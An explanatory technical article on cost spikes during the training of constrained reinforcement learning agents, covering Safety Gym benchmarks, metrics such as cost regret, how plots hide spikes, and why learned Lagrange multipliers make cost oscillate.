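# Cost spikes in the training of constrained reinforcement learning agents: causes, measurement and suppression

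## What is a cost spike?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts something the designer wants little of, such as collisions, and puts a limit on it. Many algorithms produce an agent that keeps to the limit by the end of training, but earlier in training the agent often has cost spikes, which are temporary rises in cost above the limit.

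### A robot among hazards

Most experiments on the subject run in simulation. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that set the pattern for later work. In one of the simplest, a small robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards moves about a flat arena. The arena contains a goal circle and, scattered around it, hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through. The robot earns a little reward for moving towards the goal and a lot for reaching it, after which the goal moves somewhere else. It incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends doing something unsafe, such as driving through a hazard, and 0 otherwise. Since hazards often lie on the straight line to the goal, the quickest way to earn reward often incurs cost.

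An episode is one run of 1,000 steps, and the layout changes at random before each new episode. The robot's policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into actions, here a neural network that gives a probability to each possible action. Training alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and using that experience to adjust the network's weights. Each adjustment is a training update, and the policy after an update is an iterate. Ray and colleagues trained this robot for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, which makes roughly 330 batches. They set the cost limit at 25 per episode, which allows the robot to be unsafe 2.5% of the time.

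Safety Gym has 18 tasks with constraints, built from three robots (the simple one above, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker), three jobs (reach goals, press buttons, push a box) and two densities of hazards. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after the software that linked the original to its physics simulator lost support, and added new robots, tasks with speed limits, and tasks for several agents at once. By 2026 it was the most widely used benchmark for safe continuous control, according to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a faster, related benchmark that runs on graphics processors. CRAX and *SGPC* (2026), a recent method for steadying training, still use the limit of 25.

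### Two versions of the problem

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, a reward function R, a cost function C and a limit d. For a policy π, two averages matter:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] and J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The sums run over the time steps of an episode, E is the average over the episodes that π would produce, and γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. J_C(π) is the cost return. Theoretical work usually discounts it. The Safety Gym experiments do not (they set γ to 1 and add up whole episodes), which is why a limit of 25 can mean 25 unsafe steps. The problem is then to

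maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

This asks for one policy, the final answer, and places no demand on the policies that came before it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, therefore wrote down a stricter problem as well, in which π₀, π₁, …, π_k are the iterates up to the one that training delivers:

maximise J(π_k) subject to J_C(π_m) ≤ d for every m from 0 to k.

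A training run with a large cost spike can solve the first problem perfectly well. It fails the second.

### How an update changes the policy

Updating the policy requires knowing which actions were better than usual. The advantage of an action a in a state s is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from s under the current policy and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes a and then follows the policy. The exact values are unknown, so most algorithms train a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. A cost critic predicts future cost. An update also requires measuring how far the policy has moved, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when two probability distributions p and q are identical and grows as they become more different.

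In such updates, the data come from the old policy, but the new policy will visit different states. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem with an algorithm, TRPO, that maximises a surrogate for the true return. The surrogate scores the new policy's actions using the old policy's advantages, in the states the old policy visited. At the old policy, the surrogate and the true return have the same value and slope, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. To determine how small the step must be, Schulman and colleagues proved a bound that includes a penalty for KL divergence, but they found that the penalty the theory called for would make the steps tiny. TRPO instead searches only among policies whose average KL divergence from the old one is at most a chosen δ, a set called the trust region.

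Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, aims at a similar restraint with less computation. Write r for the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two bounds. Take ε = 0.2 and an action with positive advantage. Making that action more likely improves the objective until it is 20% more likely than before, and after that there is nothing further to gain. TRPO has to solve a constrained optimisation problem at every update, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as a serious obstacle at large scale. PPO needs only ordinary gradient steps.

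Neither algorithm takes any account of cost. The most common way to bring it in is the Lagrangian objective,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ is an adjustable weight on cost. Each policy update is a step toward higher L, and each multiplier update is a step toward lower L. The multiplier update adds α(J_C − d) to λ, where α is a small learning rate, and never lets λ fall below zero. If α is 0.01 and the last batch averaged a cost of 40 against a limit of 25, λ goes up by 0.15. If the batch averaged 10, λ goes down by the same amount. Algorithms that alternate between these two updates are called primal-dual methods. While λ is fixed, the term λd is constant, so the limit d affects the policy only through changes in λ.

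By the end of training this works fairly well. Ray and colleagues tested PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on the 18 Safety Gym tasks. Its final excess over the limit averaged 2.6% of plain PPO's, and its final reward was 24% of plain PPO's.

### The shapes a spike takes

The cost return of the iterates can rise above the limit in several patterns during training, often more than one in the same run.

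Some runs begin above the cost limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, observe that early policies are usually far from safe, and that forcing the multiplier to close the gap at once leads to abrupt updates, overshoot and repeated violations. Such starts must be more common in some tasks than in others. A robot that can already roll around will run into hazards before it has learned anything, whereas one with a speed limit can't exceed it until it has learned to run.

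That second kind of task tends to produce overshoot, in which cost climbs past the limit as the agent becomes competent. The clearest example is an early one, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", was rewarded for running in a wide circle but confined to a region narrower than that circle. With a primal-dual method, the ant more or less kept to the limit for some 350 iterations. Then it learned to run, and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Its earlier compliance was not evidence of a safe policy, because it had not yet been able to do what the constraint forbade. Achiam and colleagues point out that starting with a high multiplier does not always prevent this, because the multiplier may fall again before the agent discovers the new behaviour.

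Oscillation is overshoot that repeats. Cost rises past the limit, the penalty grows until it pushes cost back below, then the penalty shrinks and cost rises again. Stooke and colleagues trained Safety Gym's four-legged robot to press buttons under a cost limit of 200 and saw the cost and the multiplier oscillate throughout training. The multiplier trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle, and this delay is the root cause of the oscillation. They found either oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. *SGPC* still describes cost oscillation near the limit as common in Lagrangian methods.

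Isolated jumps can occur even without a multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. Achiam and colleagues designed their algorithm, CPO, to keep every iterate close to the limit, and it recomputes its penalty from scratch at each update. They still warn that approximation errors can cause a "bad step" to a policy that breaks the constraint, so they added a recovery step, an update that only lowers cost. Such jumps are easy to miss in a plot. *SB-TRPO* (2025), another trust-region method, reports that temporary increases in cost are typically corrected quickly, but its main training curves are averages over the previous 20 epochs (rounds of data collection and updating), which shrinks a one-epoch jump to a twentieth of its height.

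"Cost spike" has no standard definition. Achiam and colleagues wrote of a "spike in constraint value", Ray and colleagues of "constraint-violating spikes", and Zhang and colleagues of "sharp cost spikes in early training", but none of them said how high or how brief a spike has to be. *CSPO* (2026) comes closest to defining one. It treats an epoch as safe when its average episode cost is at or below the limit, and measures how long each violation lasts from onset to recovery. However, it counts violations only after the first 30% of training, so the count excludes any early spikes.

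A cost spike is most usefully defined broadly, as any temporary rise of the cost return above the limit during training, whatever its shape. Cost that climbs but stays under the limit is not a spike, and neither is cost that exceeds the limit and never returns below it, which is a failure to satisfy the constraint. Cost that starts above the limit fits the definition a little awkwardly because it has not risen, but the excess is just as temporary and the agent incurs the same cost.

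### An average over the limit, or one bad episode

The cost return is an average over episodes, so a few high-cost episodes do not necessarily put a policy in violation. Suppose a batch of 30 episodes contains 28 with a cost of 10 and two with a cost of 160. The mean is 20. If that mean reflects the policy's true cost return, the policy satisfies a limit of 25, and the two high-cost episodes are not a cost spike. A policy that incurs a cost of 26 in every episode violates the limit, even though its worst episode is far milder.

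The confusion is easy to fall into because nobody observes the cost return directly. A learning curve shows an estimate from a modest number of episodes, and a policy right at the limit will often produce batches that average above it by chance. Tomilin and colleagues averaged 128 evaluation episodes before calling a final policy safe, but an algorithm may have only 30 during training.

A designer who cares about single episodes needs a different constraint. Ray and colleagues mention a cap on the probability that an episode's cost passes some threshold, a cap on the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes, and a separate limit in every state. The two episodes at 160 could breach any of these. The limit on expected cost remains the most widely used constraint, and most of the literature on cost spikes is about it.

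### Why a safe ending is not enough

A convergence theorem describes where a sequence of policies ends up. Replacing the first thousand policies would not change that end point, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. Achiam and colleagues make this point about primal-dual methods, where only the policy at convergence carries a guarantee. The assumption behind such a guarantee can also make violations during training worse. Stooke and colleagues note that the convergence proofs they cite require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

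In one of the CRAX tasks, a simulated humanoid must move forward without breaking a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues tracked how far several methods went over the limit during training. All of them met the limit at the end, but all except one had exceeded it along the way. Averaged over the whole of training, the excess of P3O, a penalty method, was larger than the limit itself. The exception, a trust-region method called FOCOPS, barely learned the task, so its staying within the limit is weak evidence that it prevents cost spikes.

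Whether cost spikes during training matter depends on where the agent learns. On real hardware, every intermediate policy acts in the world. Achiam and colleagues give the example of a factory robot arm that could damage itself or the plant, or hurt people nearby, while it learns to assemble a product. Stooke and colleagues mention wear on a robot's components. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that should learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them. In a simulator, an unsafe step does no physical harm, and the engineers can discard every policy but the last. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world as tasks became too complex to simulate. Ji and colleagues repeated that forecast four years later in nearly the same words, but still described simulation as the normal case.

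Spikes can do harm even there. If cost is still swinging around the limit when training stops, the run may end at a peak and produce an unsafe policy. A real system, however, may tolerate some violation, because its designers can build a safety margin into the limit. If the true tolerance is 40 and the limit is 25, a spike to 30 does no damage, but a spike to 80 does.

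## How are cost spikes measured?

Papers on constrained reinforcement learning usually report the reward and cost that the agent collects at the end of training, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes as the field's typical metrics. Neither number shows a spike that ended earlier in training, so measuring spikes requires metrics that cover the whole run. Several such metrics exist, and two different ones have the same name.

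### The measures and their formulas

Training produces K iterates, numbered 0 to K − 1. Let xₖ = J_C(πₖ) − d be the amount by which the cost of iterate πₖ exceeds the limit d, which is negative when the cost is below the limit. Let [x]₊ = max(x, 0) be the positive part of x. The table applies each formula to three invented runs of four iterates, with a limit of 25. The iterates have costs of 15, 35, 15 and 35 in run A; 15, 55, 15 and 15 in run B; and 26, 30, 28 and 16 in run C.

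| Measure | Formula | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost | J_C of the last iterate | 35 | 15 | 16 |
| Average training cost | (1/K) Σ J_C(πₖ) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Signed average violation | (1/K) Σ xₖ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violation rate | share of iterates with xₖ > 0 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Mean magnitude | Σ [xₖ]₊ ÷ number of iterates with xₖ > 0 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Maximum excess | largest [xₖ]₊ | 10 | 30 | 5 |
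| Cost regret | Σ [xₖ]₊ | 20 | 30 | 9 |

Run B has the lowest final cost and the highest spike. Real runs can also combine a low final cost with high costs earlier in training. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) trained a simulated ant that earned reward for distance and incurred cost for speeding. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier finished at a cost of 20.8 and the penalty method P3O at 21.2, both under the benchmark's usual limit of 25, but TRPO's cost regret was 2,773.5 and P3O's was 11.0.

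Average training cost is the same in all three runs because low-cost iterates offset high-cost ones. Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduces average training cost by up to 67%, violation rate by up to 74% and mean magnitude by up to 89%. The 67% reduction is the weakest evidence about spikes, since an agent that is merely more cautious all the time would also have a lower average cost.

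Violation rate makes run C look worst, although that run never exceeds the limit by more than 5. If accepting more cost yields more reward, the best permitted policy sits right at the limit, and an algorithm that has converged to it may measure slightly above the limit about half the time. A violation rate of 50% can therefore mean either wild oscillation or near-perfect convergence. The rate also depends on the unit counted, which is episodes for Zhang and colleagues and epochs in *CSPO*.

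Mean magnitude can get worse when an algorithm improves. A run with two violations, of 1 and 9, has a mean magnitude of 5, and eliminating the smaller one raises it to 9. Maximum excess depends on a single iterate, so it can't distinguish a spike that lasted one update from one that lasted a hundred, and it tends to grow with the length of the run. Cost regret reflects both frequency and size, but it counts forty violations of 1 the same as one violation of 40, even though the forty small ones may be harmless on a robot with some safety margin.

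Apart from final cost, none of the measures in the table depends on the order of the iterates, so two violations in a row score the same as two separate ones. *CSPO* measures recovery time, which it calls "time to safety". This does depend on the order, but it leaves open how to score a violation that has not ended when training stops. Excluding such a violation would make the algorithm look better than it is.

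*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* instead counts the training episodes that reached the goal and those that reached it without breaking a constraint. These counts stay comparable when the environment changes partway through training. However, neither count includes episodes that broke a constraint and never reached the goal, so the difference between the counts understates how many episodes broke a constraint.

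### Whether safe iterates can cancel unsafe ones

The signed average violation of run A is 0 because each iterate with a cost of 15 cancels one with a cost of 35. Cost regret is 20 because it takes the positive part of each violation before adding, so nothing cancels.

*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) puts the bracket outside the sum. Its experiments deploy 48 episodes per iteration and compute

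[ 48 Σ (C̄ₜ − C_max) ]₊,

where C̄ₜ is the mean cost in iteration t and C_max is the limit. For run A this is 0, however many times the pattern repeats. The paper calls the result "cumulative violation". Tomilin and colleagues use the same name for a quantity with the bracket inside the sum, which is above zero for run A. A reader who compares two papers' cumulative violations needs to check the formulas first.

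The signed total is the right measure when the cost is something like fuel from a shared tank, because using less one week makes up for using more in another. Collisions are different, because avoiding one today does not undo yesterday's. Most of the harms that motivate the subject are like collisions, so cost regret, which theorists call strong violation, is the better default. A theorem that bounds only the signed total still allows oscillations that never die down.

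### Cost regret in different units

Stooke and colleagues introduced a "cost figure of merit" in 2020:

C_FOM = Σₖ [D(πₖ) − d]₊,

where D(πₖ) is the expected cost of an episode. Milosevic and colleagues define cost regret as

CostReg₊ = Σₖ [V_c(πₖ) − b]₊,

where b is their limit, and with several constraints they add up the totals. With one constraint, the two formulas have the same form. They differ in the cost that goes in. D is undiscounted, whereas V_c discounts later steps and multiplies the sum by 1 − γ.

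The choice between discounted and undiscounted cost can change which policies count as violating. In an episode of 1,000 steps, 25 of them unsafe with a cost of 1 each, the undiscounted cost is 25 wherever the unsafe steps fall. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is about 22 if they all come at the start, 2.5 if they are evenly spread, and 0.001 if they all come at the end. A discounted measure therefore gives almost no weight to hazards that an agent hits after 900 safe steps. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ 	turns the evenly spread 2.5 into 0.025, so the cost limit must be converted to the same scale.

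The results Milosevic and colleagues report don't seem to be on the scale of their formula. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1, V_c cannot exceed 1, yet their final costs are around 20. Those figures only make sense as costs per episode, so they are closer to Stooke and colleagues' measure than the definitions suggest.

Cost regret also grows with the number of iterates. Splitting the same training data into twice as many batches roughly doubles it, even if the agent behaves the same throughout. Tomilin and colleagues remove this dependence by averaging the excess over the training steps and dividing by the limit:

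CumViol = 1/(d(T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt,

where C(t) is the measured episode cost after t environment steps and the integral runs from the start of training, T₀, to the end, T₁. For equally spaced iterates this is approximately cost regret divided by Kd. Run A scores 20/(4 × 25) = 0.2, so on average its excess was a fifth of the limit.

### How plots hide spikes

Smoothing replaces each point on a curve with an average of its neighbours. Averaging run A over two iterates at a time gives 25, 25 and 25, a flat line at the limit. Averaging any regular oscillation over one full cycle removes it completely. *SB-TRPO* averages its curves over 20 epochs, or 400,000 steps, so a single epoch at 110 among epochs at 20 would appear as 24.5, which looks safe. The cost figures behind those curves are already averages over the past 50 episodes, which blurs short events further. This matters little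 to the paper's own argument, which concerns the safety of the finished policy, but it makes the curves poor evidence about spikes.

Averaging over seeds has a similar effect. A seed is the number that starts the random choices in a run, and researchers repeat training with several seeds because the results vary. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and five runs each spike once to 65, at different times, and otherwise stay at 15. At most one run is spiking at any moment, so the mean curve never rises above 25. It shows no violation, even though every run exceeded the limit by 40. Researchers can avoid this problem by computing cost regret or maximum excess for each run before averaging. Stooke and colleagues plotted individual runs in one of their main comparisons, and the oscillations are clearly visible.

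The average may also rest on too few runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained 20 seeds per task and looked at how wide the 95% confidence interval around the final score would have been with fewer. Averaged over tasks, its half-width was 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs had similar scores by chance. In the ant experiment, the interval around TRPO-Lagrangian's 20.8 extends from 10.8 to 39.2, so it may not have finished safely.

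Removing outliers is the most direct way to lose spikes from the data. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which accompanies a widely used library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, sets out to measure violations during training, including the "extremes", or maximum violation. Its plots pool all episodes from five seeds and leave out points beyond three standard deviations. Suppose cost is usually at one level but is higher by h in a share p of the points. The high points lie (1 − p)h above the mean, and the standard deviation is h√(p(1 − p)), so the high points are more than three standard deviations from the mean whenever p is below 0.1, regardless of h. Under these assumptions, the filter deletes all the spikes if they make up less than a tenth of the data and keeps them otherwise.

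The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the values, is a milder form of the same thing. *CSPO* uses it for final cost, and Milosevic and colleagues use it for their overall comparison. It keeps one outlying run from distorting the summary, but with five seeds it may exclude the only run that spiked.

### Estimates from a few episodes

In practice, the cost in these formulas is an average over a batch of episodes, and the cost often varies widely between episodes. In one navigation task, agents trained with *SB-TRPO* finished 68% of episodes with zero cost, but the overall average was 18, so the other 32% must have averaged over 50.

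In the earlier example of a compliant policy with a cost return of 20, each episode has a 1 in 15 chance of costing 160 and otherwise costs 10. The average cost of a 30-episode batch exceeds the limit of 25 if four or more episodes cost 160, which happens about 14% of the time. Over 330 batches, these estimates would show about 45 violations and a cost regret of about 330 even if the policy never changed, although the true value of both is zero. Using 128 episodes per estimate reduces the false alarms only to about 9%.

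A batch average can also miss a real violation. If the chance of an expensive episode doubles to 2 in 15, the cost return is 30, but about 42% of batches of 30 episodes would still average 25 or less.

Noise in the cost estimates biases cost regret upward, because a batch whose estimate is too low by chance can't contribute less than zero to offset one that is too high. Noise inflates maximum excess for the same reason, but it does not bias the signed average. Smoothing reduces the noise, but running more episodes per estimate is a better remedy. On a real robot, however, each extra episode of an unsafe policy does more of the harm that the measurement is supposed to detect. Stooke and colleagues estimated their figure of merit from the training data, which requires no extra episodes but does not reduce the noise.

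Noise can also cause real violations, since the algorithm acts on its own estimates. When Milosevic and colleagues added random errors to their method's cost critic in the ant task, larger errors led to higher cost regret.

### What a careful report would give

A report on cost spikes should give the final cost, the cost regret divided by Kd, the violation rate over all iterates and the maximum excess. Readers can then calculate the mean magnitude by multiplying the normalised regret by d and dividing by the violation rate. A typical time to safety would show whether violations were brief. Researchers should calculate each figure separately for each seed, from unsmoothed and unfiltered data, and report the worst seed along with the average. They should also report the final reward, because an agent that never moves can have a cost regret of zero.

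The numbers also need to be reported with the cost limit, whether cost is discounted, the number of iterates, the number of episodes used for each estimate, and whether counting began at the first update. For the curves, a faint line for each run behind the smoothed average is enough to show the spikes.

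## Why does a learned penalty make cost oscillate?

After each batch of episodes, a standard primal-dual method updates the Lagrange multiplier by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)).

This rule makes cost oscillate because λ depends on the whole history of costs, so it lags behind the current one.

### A running total

Suppose that α is 0.01, the limit is 25, λ starts at 0, and five successive batches have average costs of 35, 45, 40, 30 and 20. The updates take λ to 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.45. Cost peaks in the second batch, but λ keeps rising for two more batches because cost is still above the limit. By the fifth batch cost is below the limit, yet the penalty after that batch (0.45) is heavier than it was after the second (0.30).

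Zhang and colleagues write λ as its starting value plus α times the sum of all past differences between the cost and its limit. Control engineers call this integral control, and Stooke and colleagues identified the standard multiplier update as an example. A heater under integral control gains power for as long as the room is too cold, so its power peaks just as the room reaches the right temperature, and the room overheats.

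The running total also sets a minimum on cost regret. Each update can raise λ by at most α times the current violation. If holding cost at the limit takes a λ of 1, and λ starts at 0 with α = 0.01, the measured violations must add up to at least 100 before λ reaches 1. A higher starting value reduces this minimum, but when *CSPO* varied the starting value for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, high values often led to overly cautious policies. Low values could lead to long violations or oscillation.

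In some problems the penalty weight λ keeps growing. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained controllers for a building's climate with a limit of zero on discomfort. Some episodes began outside the comfortable range, so every policy had a positive cost and λ could not fall. It ended at its cap of 100 in all ten runs. A faulty cost critic can have the same effect. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) constructs a problem in which the critic assigns zero cost to an unsafe action. Raising λ then has no effect on the policy, so the policy stays unsafe and λ grows without bound.

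### Platt and Barr's oscillator

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out the dynamics of learned multipliers for neural networks that solve optimisation problems. In the notation of reinforcement learning, let θ be the policy's parameters, f the quantity to minimise (the negative of the reward return, −J) and g the difference J_C − d. The analysis treats training as continuous motion:

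θ′ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ′ = αg.

A prime marks a rate of change over time, and ∇ marks a gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The first equation gives the velocity of the parameters. Differentiating it gives their acceleration,

θ″ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)θ′ − λ′∇g,

where ∇² marks a matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. Replacing λ′ with αg and collecting the terms on one side gives

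θ″ + Aθ′ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a forced oscillator, like a weight on a spring. The term αg∇g is the spring force, which pulls the parameters back towards the limit, more strongly the further away they are. The term Aθ′ is friction, and A is called the damping matrix. If the penalty were fixed, there would be no spring force or inertia, and the parameters would descend to a minimum and stop. With a learned penalty, the spring force is zero when cost returns to the limit, but the parameters are still moving and overshoot it.

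Whether the swings die out depends on A. Platt and Barr defined an energy, which is ½|θ′|² + ½αg² with α included, and showed that it changes at the rate −θ′ᵀAθ′. If A is positive definite, θ′ᵀAθ′ is positive whenever the parameters move, so the system loses energy and, as long as the parameters stay bounded, settles on the constraint. If A is zero, the system loses no energy and the swings continue forever. If A is negative in some direction, movement in that direction adds energy.

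The derivation assumes that g must equal zero, whereas a cost limit also allows g to be negative. But the same equation describes the motion whenever λ is above zero. A more serious gap is that A may not be positive definite for a neural network policy. It would be if, for example, the reward return curved downwards and the cost return curved upwards in every direction of parameter space. Platt and Barr ran into this problem when recovering a coded message from a noisy signal. Their objective was linear, so it contributed no curvature, and the basic method oscillated without damping until they added another penalty term.

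### A toy model with no friction

The simplest undamped case has a single variable, the cost x. Reward pushes cost up by 1 per update and the penalty pushes it down by λ:

x′ = 1 − λ and λ′ = α(x − 25), with λ never below 0.

Both the objective and the constraint are linear here, so A is zero. The table shows how the model evolves from x = 0 and λ = 0 with α = 0.01.

| Updates | Cost | λ | What happens |
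|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Cost is below the limit, so λ stays at 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | Cost reaches the limit with no penalty in place |
| 41 | 35 | 1 | Cost peaks, as the penalty now balances the reward |
| 56 | 25 | 2 | λ peaks, and cost is falling at full speed |
| 72 | 15 | 1 | Cost is at its lowest |
| 88 | 25 | 0 | The cycle starts again |

Cost swings 10 above and below the limit for ever, with a period of about 63 updates. If t counts updates from the moment cost first reaches 25, the solution is

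x = 25 + (1/√α) sin(√α·t) and λ = 1 − cos(√α·t).

The formulas account for the quarter-cycle delay between cost and the multiplier that Stooke and colleagues saw in training. The multiplier rises fastest when cost is furthest above the limit and stops rising only when cost is back at the limit, so it peaks a quarter of a cycle, or 16 updates, after cost does.

The size of the swing is 1/√α, so α = 0.04 reduces it to 5 and halves the period. The violation rate stays at 50% because cost still spends half of each cycle above the limit, but cost regret per update falls by half, from about 3.2 to 1.6. Making the swing ten times smaller requires a multiplier learning rate a hundred times higher.

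### What real training adds

Real training usually has some damping. Suppose the reward available from extra cost shrinks as cost rises, so that x′ = 1 − 0.05(x − 25) − λ. The curvature of 0.05 corresponds to A. With α = 0.01, the first peak is 7 above the limit instead of 10, the second is 1.4 above, and later peaks are barely visible. A run with this much curvature would show one cost spike and then settle.

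Noise counteracts the damping. The multiplier responds to a batch average, which is sometimes high or low by chance, and each error stays in the running total until later updates cancel it. These errors push λ away from its resting value and can restart oscillations that were dying out. Zhang and colleagues argue that a multiplier acting on the raw measurements amplifies this noise, because the rule responds to a passing fluctuation in cost as it would to a real trend.

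The multiplier's resting value also moves. Stooke and colleagues point out that the upward pressure on cost can change as the agent learns to earn reward. In the undamped toy model, suppose training has somehow settled at a cost of 25 with λ = 1, and the agent then discovers a behaviour that doubles the pressure from 1 to 2. The multiplier now has to reach 2, and cost rises to 35 on the way, as it did at the start. An agent that improves in several bursts can therefore have several cost spikes. The simulated ant's overshoot when it learned to run was one such spike.

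Reward scale matters for the same reason. Stooke and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 10 in a simple navigation task, which leaves the best policy unchanged but requires a λ ten times as large. Training then behaved as if they had divided the multiplier's learning rate by 10.

Some algorithms lengthen the lag by reusing stored episodes, which may come from policies that the agent no longer follows. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, reports significant overshoot when multipliers were updated very often from a large pool of such data. In the toy model, if λ responds to the cost of ten updates earlier, the first peak is 19 above the limit instead of 10.

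Benchmark measurements of plain multipliers are consistent with this slow correction. In the later part of training in *CSPO*'s experiments, PPO with a multiplier took between 5 and 26 epochs on average to get back under the limit, depending on the task. Zhang and colleagues added the standard multiplier to four algorithms in two tasks and found violation rates between 55% and 81%. A symmetrical oscillation would give 50%, so the higher rates suggest that cost also spent long periods above the limit before λ had risen enough, either because the agent started out unsafe or because it was still improving.

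### The price of a fast multiplier

If slow correction causes the spikes, a larger α should reduce them. Stooke and colleagues tested this on four Safety Gym tasks with values of α spanning several powers of ten, averaging four runs at each setting. In their main example, a four-legged robot had to reach goals among dense hazards with a cost limit of 50. As α increased, the oscillations became smaller and shorter, as the toy model predicts, and eventually disappeared. But the largest values also reduced the reward.

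To find out why, they compared α = 0.001 with α = 0.1 in a button-pressing task. Their algorithm divides the training objective by 1 + λ, so reward has weight 1/(1 + λ) and cost has weight λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 0 an update depends only on reward, and at λ = 9 cost gets 90% of the weight. With the faster multiplier (α = 0.1), the weight on cost jumped between the two extremes during the first 500 updates. Cost stayed under control, but many updates did little to improve reward, and the final return was lower.

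Noise alone can produce such jumps. In the earlier example, where a safe policy occasionally has an episode that costs 160, the average cost of a 30-episode batch typically differs from the true average by about 7. That error moves λ by 0.07 when α = 0.01 and by 0.7 when α = 0.1. In the toy model, a change of 0.7 is most of the way from no penalty to a penalty that cancels the reward.

A fast multiplier doesn't make the swings die out sooner, either. Platt and Barr found that strengthening the constraint, which is equivalent to raising α, eventually makes the oscillation faster and the time to settle longer. In the damped toy model, once α is large enough to make cost oscillate, raising it further doesn't change how quickly the swings fade. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual summary, that a slow multiplier leads to constraint violations and an aggressive one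 makes the policy too conservative. Experiments by Stooke and colleagues support both claims, and also show a useful range in between, where a faster multiplier reduces violations with little loss of reward. Rules that respond to the current violation or its trend, such as PID control, are meant to widen that range.

### Why proofs ask for a slow one

Convergence theory, by contrast, favours a slow multiplier. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved convergence for an algorithm in which the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier λ slowest. Their analysis of the policy treats the critic as already accurate and λ as constant.

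This separation prevents oscillation. If λ hardly changes while the policy learns, the policy can become the best response to the current penalty, and cost then depends on λ alone. A higher λ gives a lower cost, so λ can rise steadily to the value that meets the limit and stop there. But if λ starts too low, every policy violates the constraint until λ reaches that value.

In the damped toy model, lowering α from 0.01 to 0.0004 eliminates a brief oscillation but increases the total cost regret from 180 to 2,500. At the lower value, cost rises to 16 above the limit and then falls so slowly that it is still more than 1 above the limit about 350 updates later, which is longer than the whole 330-batch training run described earlier. The slower run would look smoother on a plot, but it does about fourteen times as much harm if every unit of excess cost counts the same.

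Stooke and colleagues note that, in practice, algorithms only partly optimise the policy between multiplier updates. The separation that the proof relies on is then incomplete, so oscillation can return.

A guarantee on average cost is easier to obtain, but it also permits oscillation. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* shows that the average excess over K multiplier updates is at most the net rise in λ divided by αK, apart from a constant that depends on how often the updates occur. If λ grows more slowly than K, the long-run average cost meets the limit. The undamped toy model satisfies this condition because its λ never exceeds 2, but it violates the limit half the time. The paper notes that the result does not bound the number of violating episodes or prove that the policies converge.

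### No single right value

All these difficulties come from having to find λ during training. An engineer who knew the right value in advance could fix it and avoid the feedback loop. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how practical that is. They trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using ten seeds for each, and compared the best fixed value with two learned multipliers, the standard one and a PID version, at two cost limits per task. The study took 2,480 runs.

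The best multiplier λ differed between tasks and between cost limits in the same task. Different reward scales are unlikely to explain this, because the training procedure balanced the reward and cost gradients so that λ = 1 gave them equal influence. Results also varied widely between seeds. In one running task with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier chosen for that limit gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs were far over the limit even though the average was under it.

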